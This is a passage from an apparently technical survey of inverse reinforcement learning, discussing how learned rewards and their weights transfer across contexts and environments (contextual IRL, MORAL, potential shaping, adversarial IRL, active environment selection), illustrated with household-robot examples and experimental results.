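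Demonstrations also may not determine the weights precisely enough to reuse them in a new context. Suppose closing a gap of 0.1 between groups lowers accuracy by 0.03 in one state and by 0.12 in another. With a weight of 1 on accuracy, any fairness weight above 0.3 closes the gap in the first state, but only a weight above 1.2 does so in the second. An expert would therefore make the same decisions in the first state with a fairness weight of 0.5 or 5, but different decisions in the second. Blandin and Kash acknowledge this general difficulty and add that a biased expert will pass on the bias.

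### Computing the weights from the context

If the right balance depends on circumstances that a program can measure, it can try to learn the dependence itself. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, describe each context by a list of d numbers, c, that stays fixed during a task. In their main medical example it contains facts about a patient such as age and weight. The reward in context c is

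R_c(s) = f(c) · φ(s), with f(c) = cᵀW.

Here φ(s) is the list of k features of a state, and W is a table with one row for each entry of the context and one column for each feature. The theory assumes that the mapping from context to weights is linear and that the entries of c are non-negative and add up to 1, so every context is a mixture of d pure cases. For example, a car that is 70% ambulance and 30% bus gets 0.7 times the ambulance's weights plus 0.3 times the bus's.

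To find W, the program uses expected discounted feature counts, as CNIRL does. If μ is the list of a policy's counts, its expected reward is f(c) · μ. The program minimises

Loss(W) = E_c [ max_π f_W(c) · (μ_c^π − μ_c*) ],

where μ_c* belongs to the expert and E_c averages over contexts. For each context, the bracket measures how much more the best possible behaviour would earn than the expert's, according to the reward under consideration. It can't be negative, and it is zero if the expert's behaviour is already optimal. With a linear mapping the loss is convex, so the program can't get stuck in a solution that is only better than its neighbours, as CNIRL can. A loss of zero still doesn't prove that W is right. A reward that gives every state the same score also achieves it, because every behaviour is then optimal.

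At each step, the program takes one context, plans the best behaviour under its current W, and compares the feature totals of that behaviour with the expert's. If a car that is 70% ambulance and 30% bus leaves the road 3 more times than the expert would, the program lowers the weight on leaving the road in both rows, in proportion to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the ambulance row and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the bus row. One demonstration per context is enough because errors from individual demonstrations average out. The upper bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

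Belogolovsky and colleagues first tried this on a simulated three-lane highway, where the context set the priority of speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. In contexts it hadn't seen in training, the program came close to the expert's total reward. It came close again in a simulator of sepsis treatment built from hospital data, even though it often chose different actions from the expert's, because several treatments could be about equally good.

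A cloned policy in the same simulator matched the expert almost perfectly on its training contexts, but needed far more data to do well on others. The reward changes gradually with the context, while the best action can change abruptly. In the earlier example, the detour's reward is 1 lower than the direct route's before any penalty for disturbing a guest, so a waiter should switch to the detour as soon as that penalty passes 1. A clone has to learn where such switches happen in every state, but a reward learner only has to learn the penalty.

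### Physicians' records and the linear assumption

The same researchers then used records of physicians treating 14,591 sepsis patients. The context had seven entries, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. Every four hours, the program chose one of five dose ranges for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows the physicians' true reward, so the researchers could only count how often the program's choice matched the physician's. They trained on 60% of the patients and tested on a separate 20%.

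| Method | Doses matched |
|---|---|
| Contextual IRL, neural network mapping | 83.7% |
| Cloning | 73.1% |
| Contextual IRL, linear mapping | 45.2% |

The theory assumes a linear mapping, which did much worse than cloning, so its guarantees don't apply to the network that worked. Belogolovsky and colleagues see the network's success as a sign that physicians tailor treatment to the patient, and point out that two earlier methods matched 80% and 79% of doses on similar data. A more direct test would be to remove the seven patient facts from the same network's input and measure how much worse it did. Their comparison also lacks a baseline that always guesses the most common dose, which would show how hard the task is. In the simulator, matching actions had already proved an imperfect guide to reward.

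### Between the demonstrations and beyond them

Like CNIRL's test contexts, the "unseen" contexts in these experiments were similar to the training contexts. The highway contexts were drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures, and the test patients came from the same database as the training patients. Each unseen context was a new list of numbers, but it lay among the lists the program had learned from.

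Belogolovsky and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how close a new context is to old ones. Suppose the program already has optimal policies for several contexts c₁, …, c_N, and the dynamics are the same in all of them. In a new context c, it can skip the planning and take whichever action looks best when it scores the old policies by the new reward. The expected reward it gives up is at most

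2φ_max / (1 − γ) · minⱼ ‖c − cⱼ‖∞,

where φ_max measures how large rewards can get and the last factor is the largest difference in any entry between c and the nearest old context. With φ_max at 1 and γ at 0.9, a largest difference of 0.05 costs at most 1 point, when no policy can earn more than 10. The bound covers only the cost of not planning afresh. If W itself is wrong, the program may follow the wrong reward very efficiently.

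A linear mapping can go wrong even when it fits every demonstration. Suppose the weight on approaching a guest is −1 when she is idle, 3 when she waves, and −2 when she is idle during a speech. A linear mapping fits all three by adding 4 for a wave and subtracting 1 for a speech. For a guest who waves during the speech, it gives −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so the robot walks over to her. If the human waiters' rule is not to serve during a speech, the weight should be negative. A neural network could represent that rule, but the three kinds of demonstration are equally consistent with the linear mapping.

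Extrapolating a trend in the weights is risky too. If the weight on keeping clear of idle guests is 1 at a party of 10 and 2 at a party of 20, a straight line gives 10 at a party of 100. A robot using that weight could barely move, even though people in a crowd usually tolerate being brushed past.

Even between demonstrations, interpolation can give the wrong weights if a norm has a sharp threshold. Suppose waiters offer wine only to guests aged 18 or over, and the program has learned a weight of −3 at age 10 and +3 at age 30. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 20, so the robot refuses wine to guests aged 18 and 19. With more demonstrations near age 18, a flexible mapping could learn the threshold. Interpolation is fairly safe where there are demonstrations close by on all sides and the right weights change gradually between them. Many norms have thresholds and exceptions,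 so it is hard to assume that the weights change gradually.

### Asking a person

A designer can also set the weight by hand and see what happens. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed a simulated robot in a burning warehouse. Its task was to spend time on a particular square, for example to fight the fire, while lost workers wandered about and needed to be picked up. Ten human demonstrations showed the robot going to the workers and ignoring the task. Peschl used adversarial IRL, which trains a reward by having a network tell the expert's actions from the robot's, and mixed the learned reward f with the task reward r₀:

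λ f + (1 − λ) r₀.

With λ at 0.1, the robot picked up the workers and still did its task. The demonstrators never had to do the robot's own job, which removes one of Wu and Lin's objections to IRL. But somebody had to choose λ, and Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with one another.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, drop both requirements. The name stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. The method first runs adversarial IRL separately on each expert's demonstrations, which gives one reward per expert. It divides each by the total reward that an imitation of that expert earns, to bring them to a similar scale. A designer can add an ordinary task reward as a further part. MORAL then learns the weights in a loop:

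1. It starts with a uniform distribution over non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1.
2. It takes the average weights and trains the robot for a while on the resulting reward.
3. During training, it samples pairs of the robot's own trips and saves the pair that it expects to be most informative.
4. It shows this pair to a person, who chooses the better trip.
5. It updates the distribution over weights and returns to step 2.

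The update uses a version of the noisy-expert formula. If r(τ) lists a trip's total under each part, the probability that the person prefers trip 1 to trip 2 is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | w) = exp(w · r(τ₁)) / (exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂))).

For example, two settings of the weights might start out equally likely, one with 0.8 on deliveries and 0.2 on helping people, and the other with the reverse. Trip 1 scores 5 for deliveries and 1 for helping, and trip 2 scores 2 and 4. Under the first setting, the trips' weighted scores are 4.2 and 2.4, so the person has a 14% chance of choosing trip 2. Under the second, the weighted scores are 1.8 and 3.6, and the chance is 86%. If the person chooses trip 2, the probability of the second setting, which favours helping, rises from 50% to 86%.

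For step 3, MORAL favours pairs for which either answer would count against many of the remaining weights. Under the paper's formula, it chooses the pair whose predicted answer, averaged over the weights, is closest to 50–50. Two identical trips would also be predicted at 50–50, but comparing them would teach the robot nothing. In practice, the method seems to find better pairs. When the researchers replaced its choices with random ones, the results were less accurate, and 50 random questions did worse than 25.

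The first test, called Emergency, resembles the burning warehouse. Six people are lost on a 6-by-6 grid, and the robot has 75 steps to escort them out and fight the fire. A program supplied 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. Another program answered the questions, always choosing the trip that saved more people and breaking ties by time spent on the fire. After 25 questions, the robot saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. After only ten questions, it consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire.

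An older method that learns a single reward entirely from comparisons saved 5.62 people after 1,000 questions, and spent only about 12 steps on the fire. MORAL's advantage comes partly from having the demonstrations and the task reward, which the older method lacked. Still, the comparison suggests that a few answers can help a lot once the component rewards are available.

### Experts who disagree

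In the introductory example, a single reward suited neither the waiters who followed the norm nor those who ignored it. MORAL avoids this by learning a separate reward for each expert. In its second test, Delivery, the robot has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid with 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases to avoid. One simulated expert only helped people and the other only cleaned, but both avoided the vases. The researchers varied the desired ratio of deliveries, helping and cleaning, using every combination of the numbers 1 to 3. With 25 questions per run, the robot came close to most of the desired ratios.

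No question mentioned the vases, yet for suitable ratios the robot avoided them while making a reasonable number of deliveries. It broke more vases when deliveries had a high weight, because the hand-written delivery reward has no penalty for breaking them. If each of the two experts' rewards subtracts 2 for a broken vase and has a weight of 0.1, breaking one lowers the total reward by 0.4. With a weight of 0.8 on deliveries, the robot gets more total reward by walking over a vase if that lets it make one more delivery.

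The researchers also removed the delivery reward and had the answering program prefer whichever trip broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both experts' rewards penalise breaking vases, and the weights can't be negative, so no set of answers could turn the penalty into a bonus. Peschl and colleagues note that this protection holds only if every reward being combined encourages safe behaviour. It covers norms that all the experts share, while disputed norms are settled by the person who answers.

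When experts disagree about a norm, it matters how the robot compromises between them. Peschl and colleagues prove that when the weights add up to 1, the robot's behaviour minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the experts' behaviour, as modelled by IRL. If actions have predictable effects, the robot in effect multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose one expert interrupts a speech to serve a guest 50% of the time and another does so 1% of the time. With equal weights, the robot's probabilities of interrupting and staying away are proportional to √(0.5 × 0.01) and √(0.5 × 0.99), so it interrupts about 9% of the time. Averaging would give about 25%. An expert who almost never does something can therefore nearly veto it. This is probably desirable for a prohibition, but it could also let one very cautious expert stop the robot from helping.

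MORAL requires each demonstration to be labelled with the expert who gave it, and Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that learning a reward for every expert may not be feasible with large collections of real behaviour. Programs gave all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. The researchers made some answers random to imitate human inconsistency. Error rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random, but even at 30% MORAL did slightly better than it did with randomly chosen questions and no random answers.

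### When a feature matters more or less

Retuning the weights for every context may be unnecessary if the person's priorities haven't changed. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm near a stove. The arm can pass freely over the stove when it is off, but should keep farther away as the stove heats up. The person values safety over speed throughout, and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety.

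Their method therefore learns a calibrated version of each feature,

φ′ᵢ = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s),

which takes the original feature and the whole state, including the heat of the stove. With the stove off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere. A weighted sum of the calibrated features then gives the reward. To train gᵢ, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, or whether they are equal. In the waiter's case, it might ask only about distance from guests, and learn that distance matters for idle guests but not for those who are waving.

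In three simulated tabletop tasks, the researchers compared calibrated features with methods that learn a shared representation from many tasks. They allowed each method 100 preliminary questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three, then had it learn new priorities from further comparisons. Calibrated features needed up to ten times fewer further comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. The simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes, so the experiment can't show how well it works for people whose priorities themselves shift with context.

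Twelve people also taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. Their ratings improved as the number of questions rose from 25 to 50, then levelled off. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same pattern and the other six described five variants. For the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variants. People can thus share a norm such as "keep sharp things away from people" but differ over how context should affect it, and a single weight per norm would not capture that difference.

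The method had trouble learning that a feature can be irrelevant. In some simulations, it still gave a little weight to distance from the stove when the stove was off, apparently because the randomly chosen questions included too few such situations. It also needs features that people understand well enough to answer questions about.

### Shared values, different priorities

Sometimes the new context is a new person. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that members of a society agree on what each value means but weight the values differently. Their method learns one reward for each value from comparisons, then applies IRL to a person's behaviour to find their weights.

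In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, and so takes the highway, although it is less efficient. But if the robot had learned sustainability on half the scale, the same weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and favour the city. For the weights to be meaningful, the robot must learn the right scale for each value as well as which route is better by that value.

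Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask people to compare options by saying how much better one is than the other. They prove that if the comparisons link all the options together, a reward that fits the answers perfectly differs from the true one only by a constant on those options. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen options are enough to recover it. When people can't say exactly how much better an option is, the researchers suggest approximating the difference from ratings on a scale.

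They use two simulations. In one, firefighters with different priorities balance professional practice against saving as many people as possible, in a model with 1,200 states. In the other, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency on 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The agents in both simulations act on a weighted sum of shared values, but real people may disagree about the values themselves. Two waiters who care equally about politeness may disagree about whether offering a drink to an idle guest is polite, and no weights on a shared politeness reward could represent both.

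### What each method needs when the context changes

| Method | Learned beforehand | Needed at the change |
|---|---|---|
| Blandin and Kash | Fixed weights on accuracy and fairness | Nothing from an expert, but labelled data from the new setting |
| Belogolovsky and colleagues | A mapping from context to weights | A measurement of the context |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | How context affects each feature | The context as part of the state, and a few comparisons if priorities change |
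| Peschl and colleagues | One reward per expert | About 25 comparisons and more training |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | One reward per value | Recorded behaviour of the new person |

A robot that keeps its old weights cannot detect when they no longer fit. A robot that computes its weights can respond only to what it measures, so if its description of a party leaves out speeches, it cannot distinguish a party with a speech from one without. Human answers can correct both kinds of error, but acting on them takes time. In Delivery, MORAL spread its 25 questions over 8 million steps of simulated experience, or 320,000 steps per question. That is workable for a host who is planning a different kind of party next month, but far too slow once a speech has started.

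Belogolovsky and colleagues also analyse learning from an expert who watches the robot and steps in only when it does badly. The program keeps a region of possible tables W that contains the true one, and acts on the table at the region's centre. Whenever the robot falls too far short, the expert's demonstration rules out half of the region. The number of these failures stays below a limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of entries in W, even if an opponent chooses the contexts. Unlike the tests on held-out contexts, this guarantee doesn't depend on new contexts resembling old ones. But it assumes that the mapping is linear, an assumption that failed badly on the physicians' records, and it needs an expert who can judge the robot's behaviour in every context it meets.

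## Theory: when a learned reward carries over to a new environment

Reweighting a set of learned rewards helps only if the rewards themselves are right in the new environment, and demonstrations often fit several rewards equally well. Suppose a household robot has to carry towels from the hallway to the laundry room, either through the left door and a corridor or through the right door and the bathroom. The robot watches a housekeeper make the trip, always while someone is in the bathroom, and she nearly always goes left.

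Perhaps using the left door earns 3 points, or perhaps walking in on someone costs 3 points. With β at 1, and ignoring the discount factor for now, the noisy-expert formula gives the left door the same probability either way:

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.95.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the odds between them stay the same no matter how many trips the robot observes.

Now a builder swaps the rooms, so that the left door leads to the bathroom. A robot that likes left doors walks in on someone 95% of the time, while a robot that avoids occupied bathrooms does so 5% of the time. Watching the housekeeper make one trip in the altered house would leave the robot almost sure which preference she has. If she goes right, the odds that she is avoiding the bathroom rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, which raises the probability the robot gives that explanation from 50% to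 95%.

### Potential shaping

A wrong reward can be much less obvious than a liking for left doors. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping changes a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. The robot gets an advance of γΦ when it enters a state and pays back Φ when it leaves. Over a whole trip the advances and repayments cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping never changes the optimal policy, whatever Φ is. IRL therefore can't tell a shaped reward from the original unless something limits the rewards it considers.

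Suppose that in the original house γ is 0.9, each step spent in the occupied bathroom carries a penalty of 3, and the potential is 40 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, left door | 0 | 36 |
| Hallway, right door | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, walk on | 0 | −40 |
| Bathroom, walk on | −3 | −3 |

Going left totals 36 − 0.9 × 40 = 0 under the shaped reward, and going right totals −0.9 × 3 = −2.7. The true reward gives the same totals. If the rooms are swapped, the shaped reward gives 36 − 2.7 = 33.3 for the left door, which now leads to the bathroom, and −36 for the right. The robot walks in on someone because it still receives the 36 for going left but never enters the corridor, where the 40 is deducted.

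This happens because the table lists rewards by state and action only. If it also listed where each action led, the robot would get its 36 points for reaching the corridor through either door, and swapping the rooms would do no harm. Changing the discount factor could still make the robot take the wrong route. Raising γ to 0.99 in the original house makes the left door worth 36 − 39.6 = −3.6 and the right door −2.97, so the robot goes through the bathroom.

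### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these failures are general. They consider the three usual models of an expert: one who always acts optimally, the noisy expert, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Even if the learner knows which model is correct and has unlimited demonstrations from one environment, none of the models guarantees that the learned reward will have the same optimal policies as the true reward once the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

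This result still holds when the reward depends on where each action leads. In the original house, the left door never opens onto the bathroom, so a reward of +100 for "left door, then bathroom" is consistent with every demonstration. If an action can have several outcomes, the learned reward may also be too high for one and too low for another, as long as the average is right. When the probabilities of those outcomes change, the average becomes wrong.

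The result about discount factors surprised Skalse and Abate more, because researchers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out which value an expert's behaviour reflects. Changing the starting position is harmless, provided that the expert could reach every state in the original environment. In that case, a learned reward that has the right optimal policies from the hallway also has them from the kitchen.

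This result only rules out a guarantee, so a particular learned reward may still transfer well. It also counts transfer as successful only if the learned reward gives exactly the right optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expect that small changes in the dynamics would usually lead to similar optimal policies. They also note that the negative results may not hold if the learner is restricted to a class of rewards that includes the true one. For example, a robot restricted to rewards for rooms cannot learn a bonus for left doors.

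### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Adversarial IRL, which supplied the component rewards for MORAL, uses a restriction of this kind. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the robot:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)).

Here π is the robot's current policy and f is a function that the program learns. Training repeats four steps:

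1. The robot acts under its current policy.
2. The program trains the classifier to distinguish the robot's steps from the expert's.
3. It sets the robot's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π(a | s).
4. It improves the robot's policy on that reward.

If the housekeeper goes left 95% of the time and the untrained robot picks doors at random, the ideal classifier gives a left turn a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 66% chance of being hers. The robot's reward is then log(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64 for going left and log(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ −2.3 for going right, so it learns to go left. Once it matches her, the classifier can do no better than 50%, the training reward is zero everywhere, and the program keeps the function f rather than this reward.

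If f can be any function of state and action, it ends up as the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. In the hallway that is about −0.05 for the left door and −3 for the right, which amounts to "left is good". Fu and colleagues found that such rewards just encouraged the robot to mimic the expert, even after the environment had changed. They therefore split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

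The learned reward is the function g, which depends only on the state. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so they can represent whatever shaping is needed for the classifier, and the program discards them afterwards.

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They prove that a learned state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the original environment, and that environment is "decomposable". In their simulations, state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

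A state-only reward is limiting for norms, because many norms concern how people do things. A robot ends up in the same bedroom whether or not it knocked first. The designer can distinguish the two cases by adding "has just knocked" to the state, but has to think of it beforehand.

Roughly, decomposability means that the possible moves link the states tightly enough to rule out shaping by a state-only reward. The house with two doors isn't decomposable. Suppose γ is so close to 1 that discounting doesn't matter, and consider a reward of −10 for the hallway, 10 for the corridor and 7 for the occupied bathroom. Going left totals 0 and going right totals −3, just as under the true reward. Then the builder removes the corridor, so that the left door opens straight into the laundry room. Going left now totals −10 and going right still totals −3, so the robot goes through the bathroom. Fu and colleagues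 mention that letting the agent stay where it is can make an environment decomposable, as it would here. The housekeeper could then collect 10 points per step under this reward by standing in the corridor, so seeing the housekeeper walk on would be evidence against it.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to verify. They propose a condition on the matrix P of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another. With a state-only reward and γ approaching 1, they claim that the learned reward transfers to all dynamics if

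rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix, |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent rows. They then ask how often this holds when nobody knows P. If its rows are random, P − I almost certainly has the required rank when there are many states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when adversarial IRL has transferred badly in practice, the fault lay with the algorithm that trained the policy, and they recommend using different algorithms for learning the reward and for reusing it.

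The proof by Zhang and colleagues seems to have a gap. The original house satisfies the rank condition because every trip ends in the laundry room. Yet the reward of −10, 10 and 7 fits the housekeeper there and fails once the corridor is gone. They reach their conclusion by solving an equation in which the difference between the learned and true rewards is already zero. Random matrices are also an odd model of a building, since they let the robot jump from any room to any other in one step. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to environments with a few obstacles, but in their maze simulations the matrix moved further from the ideal pattern as the barriers got wider.

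### Learning from two environments

The other way to narrow down the reward is to watch experts in more than one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the main result to Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022). It applies to noisy experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics, P⁰ and P¹, and it assumes that the learner knows their policies perfectly. The reward may depend on actions as well as states. The learner can recover it, up to a constant added everywhere, exactly when

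rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Up to sign, the matrix E − γP maps a potential to the change it makes to the reward under dynamics P. Each environment therefore has its own set of reward changes that its expert's behavior can't reveal, and a wrong reward fits both experts' behavior only if it differs from the true reward by a change in both sets. The rank condition means that the only changes in both sets are those that add a constant to the reward, which doesn't affect the optimal policy in this model.

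For the towel robot, a demonstration in the swapped house rules out the shaped reward with 36 points for the left door, because the housekeeper goes right and that reward strongly favours going left. It doesn't rule out the reward of −10, 10 and 7, because each route in either house passes through exactly one of the two rooms. A demonstration in the house without a corridor would rule out that reward. The second environment has to differ from the first in a way that helps distinguish between the rewards that the first demonstration left possible.

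Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition isn't enough when the learner has a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, one of which earns 1 point per step. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the other, one action in one state changes the probability of moving to each state by a tiny amount β (here a probability, not the expert's reliability). The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the experts have almost no influence over their reward, so they behave almost at random, and the opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do determine the next state, an agent with the opposite reward does very badly.

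They therefore replace exact recovery with a tolerance. A learned reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the best policy for r̂ falls at most ε short of the best possible total under the true reward. The size of ε depends on how different the experts' environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this by the angle θ between the two collections of hidden changes, leaving aside the constant that the collections always share. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under r̂, then r̂ is ε-transferable to every possible dynamics with

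ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. With an angle of 60°, dividing by the sine term multiplies the error by 4. With an angle of 6°, it multiplies the error by about 365.

The constants can make the bound very loose. In the usual model of a noisy expert, σ can shrink exponentially as the expert looks further ahead or becomes more consistent. A housekeeper who never enters an occupied bathroom doesn't show how large the penalty for entering is, much as the fairness experts' decisions didn't show their weights. A housekeeper who occasionally goes in would reveal more about the size of the penalty.

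Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound showing that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close to the original one. This qualifies Skalse and Abate's negative result. More demonstrations improve the bound only up to a point, because part of it depends on how far the new dynamics are from the old.

An experiment tested the two-expert result on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. One programmed expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each gave between a thousand and a million demonstrations. The learned reward was then evaluated with a south wind, and on a windless grid with the controls swapped. As predicted, the reward transferred better when stronger winds made the experts' environments more different.

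### Choosing where to watch next

If variety matters, the learner might benefit from choosing the environments itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an agent that unlocks doors in a maze for a partner whose destination it doesn't know. The agent's choice of doors determines the maze in which it observes her. In one example, the goal stays in the top right corner across three layouts, but standard IRL infers a noticeably different reward from each. The paper's algorithm chooses a sequence of layouts to identify the goal quickly.

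*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees on how many demonstrations this takes. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list, and an expert supplies m demonstrations there. The aim is to learn a reward whose worst loss across the list is as small as possible. This setup suits a robotics lab, where moving objects or changing their weight is easy but every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time.

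The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates the weights. For each environment it computes an information matrix H_P, which describes how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each weight or combination of weights. If the behaviour wouldn't respond at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help. The learner adds up the matrices for the environments it has already used to get H, and scores each candidate for the next round by

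g(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH v),

where v is a direction in which the weights could be wrong. The score is high if the candidate is informative about something that past demonstrations revealed little about.

Suppose one weight concerns the bathroom and the other the left door, and each demonstration in house A gives 1 unit of information about the bathroom and 0.1 about the door. After ten demonstrations in house A, the learner has 10 units about the bathroom and 1 about the door. A demonstration in house B would give 0.2 units about the bathroom and 1 about the door. Another demonstration in house A scores 0.1 and one in house B scores 1, so the learner asks for a demonstration in house B.

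The calculation needs a rough estimate of the weights, because the expert's sensitivity depends on them. The learner therefore starts with a warm-up phase in which it cycles through the list, and switches to choosing by score afterwards. If the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds, the worst loss across the list is at most about

d⋆ · d / (n · m),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number adjusted for noise. Twice as many rounds roughly halve the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas the corresponding bound for cycling throughout grows with every environment on it, including redundant ones. Extra demonstrations per round help up to a limit, after which the bound stops improving until the expert works under other dynamics.

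Villin and colleagues add a term for an environment that isn't on the list. This term doesn't shrink with n, and it measures how much good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. If every house on the list has the bathroom on the right, the term stays the same however long the housekeeper works.

### Variety against number

In the main experiment, each environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated dynamics. The learner had a list of ten environments and 100 demonstrations from a programmed expert, and the researchers then tested it on 1,000 environments it had never seen. In one version, the ten environments all differed to about the same degree, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and some were unlike the rest. The figures are the worst losses, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

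| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by score from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing by score after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Spreading the same 100 demonstrations over the evenly varied list of environments cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Choosing environments carefully then added little, because all of them were about equally useful, but it mattered much more on the uneven list. When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well.

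IRL in a single environment also did worse than cloning on both lists. This is a problem for the main argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy. The learner had a separate weight for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, so it could easily represent rewards like "left is good". A state-only reward might have done better, but a designer who can't justify that restriction shouldn't count on IRL to beat cloning when the demonstrations come from a single environment.

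The researchers also used 100 random mazes of 49 squares, in which the agent had to reach one of three goals and wait there. Choosing by score from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. But the guarantee covers the version with a warm-up, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues consider the warm-up overcautious.

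The learner often asked for mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert with nothing to gain wanders evenly, which reveals that the other squares are all worth the same. This inference works for a programmed expert that follows the noisy-expert formula exactly. But a person in an unsolvable maze would probably stop or ask why, and the learner would misread either response as a preference for standing still.

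The guarantees also assume that the expert is optimal apart from noise and that β is known. If the expert falls short of this, the shortfall adds a proportional error that more demonstrations don't remove. The mazes all have the same 49 squares and differ only in their walls, so they don't test whether features keep their meaning in another building. An experiment with a cooking game also involved transfer between layouts, with human players rather than programmed demonstrators.

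### Rewards that follow a correlate

Villin and colleagues' learner knows the relevant features from the start. A robot that learns from raw measurements has to discover them, so it has many more ways to be wrong. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had a robot arm carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The arm's reward could depend on 19 numbers describing the positions and rotations of everything in the scene. A demonstrator who moves the mug in a curve around the laptop may want to keep it away from the laptop, keep it near the person, or may just like curved paths. With few demonstrations, learned rewards tend to depend on whichever details happened to vary with the one the demonstrator intended.

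Their remedy uses an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model lists which of the 19 numbers the instruction makes relevant. During training, the program randomly alters the others and penalises any resulting change in the reward. This did up to 15% better than earlier methods that also received the instructions, with up to 4.7 times less data. The gain indirectly suggests how much the older rewards had relied on irrelevant details. The main simulations used programmed people whose preferences were built from five features, such as distance from the laptop, so the researchers knew which details were irrelevant.

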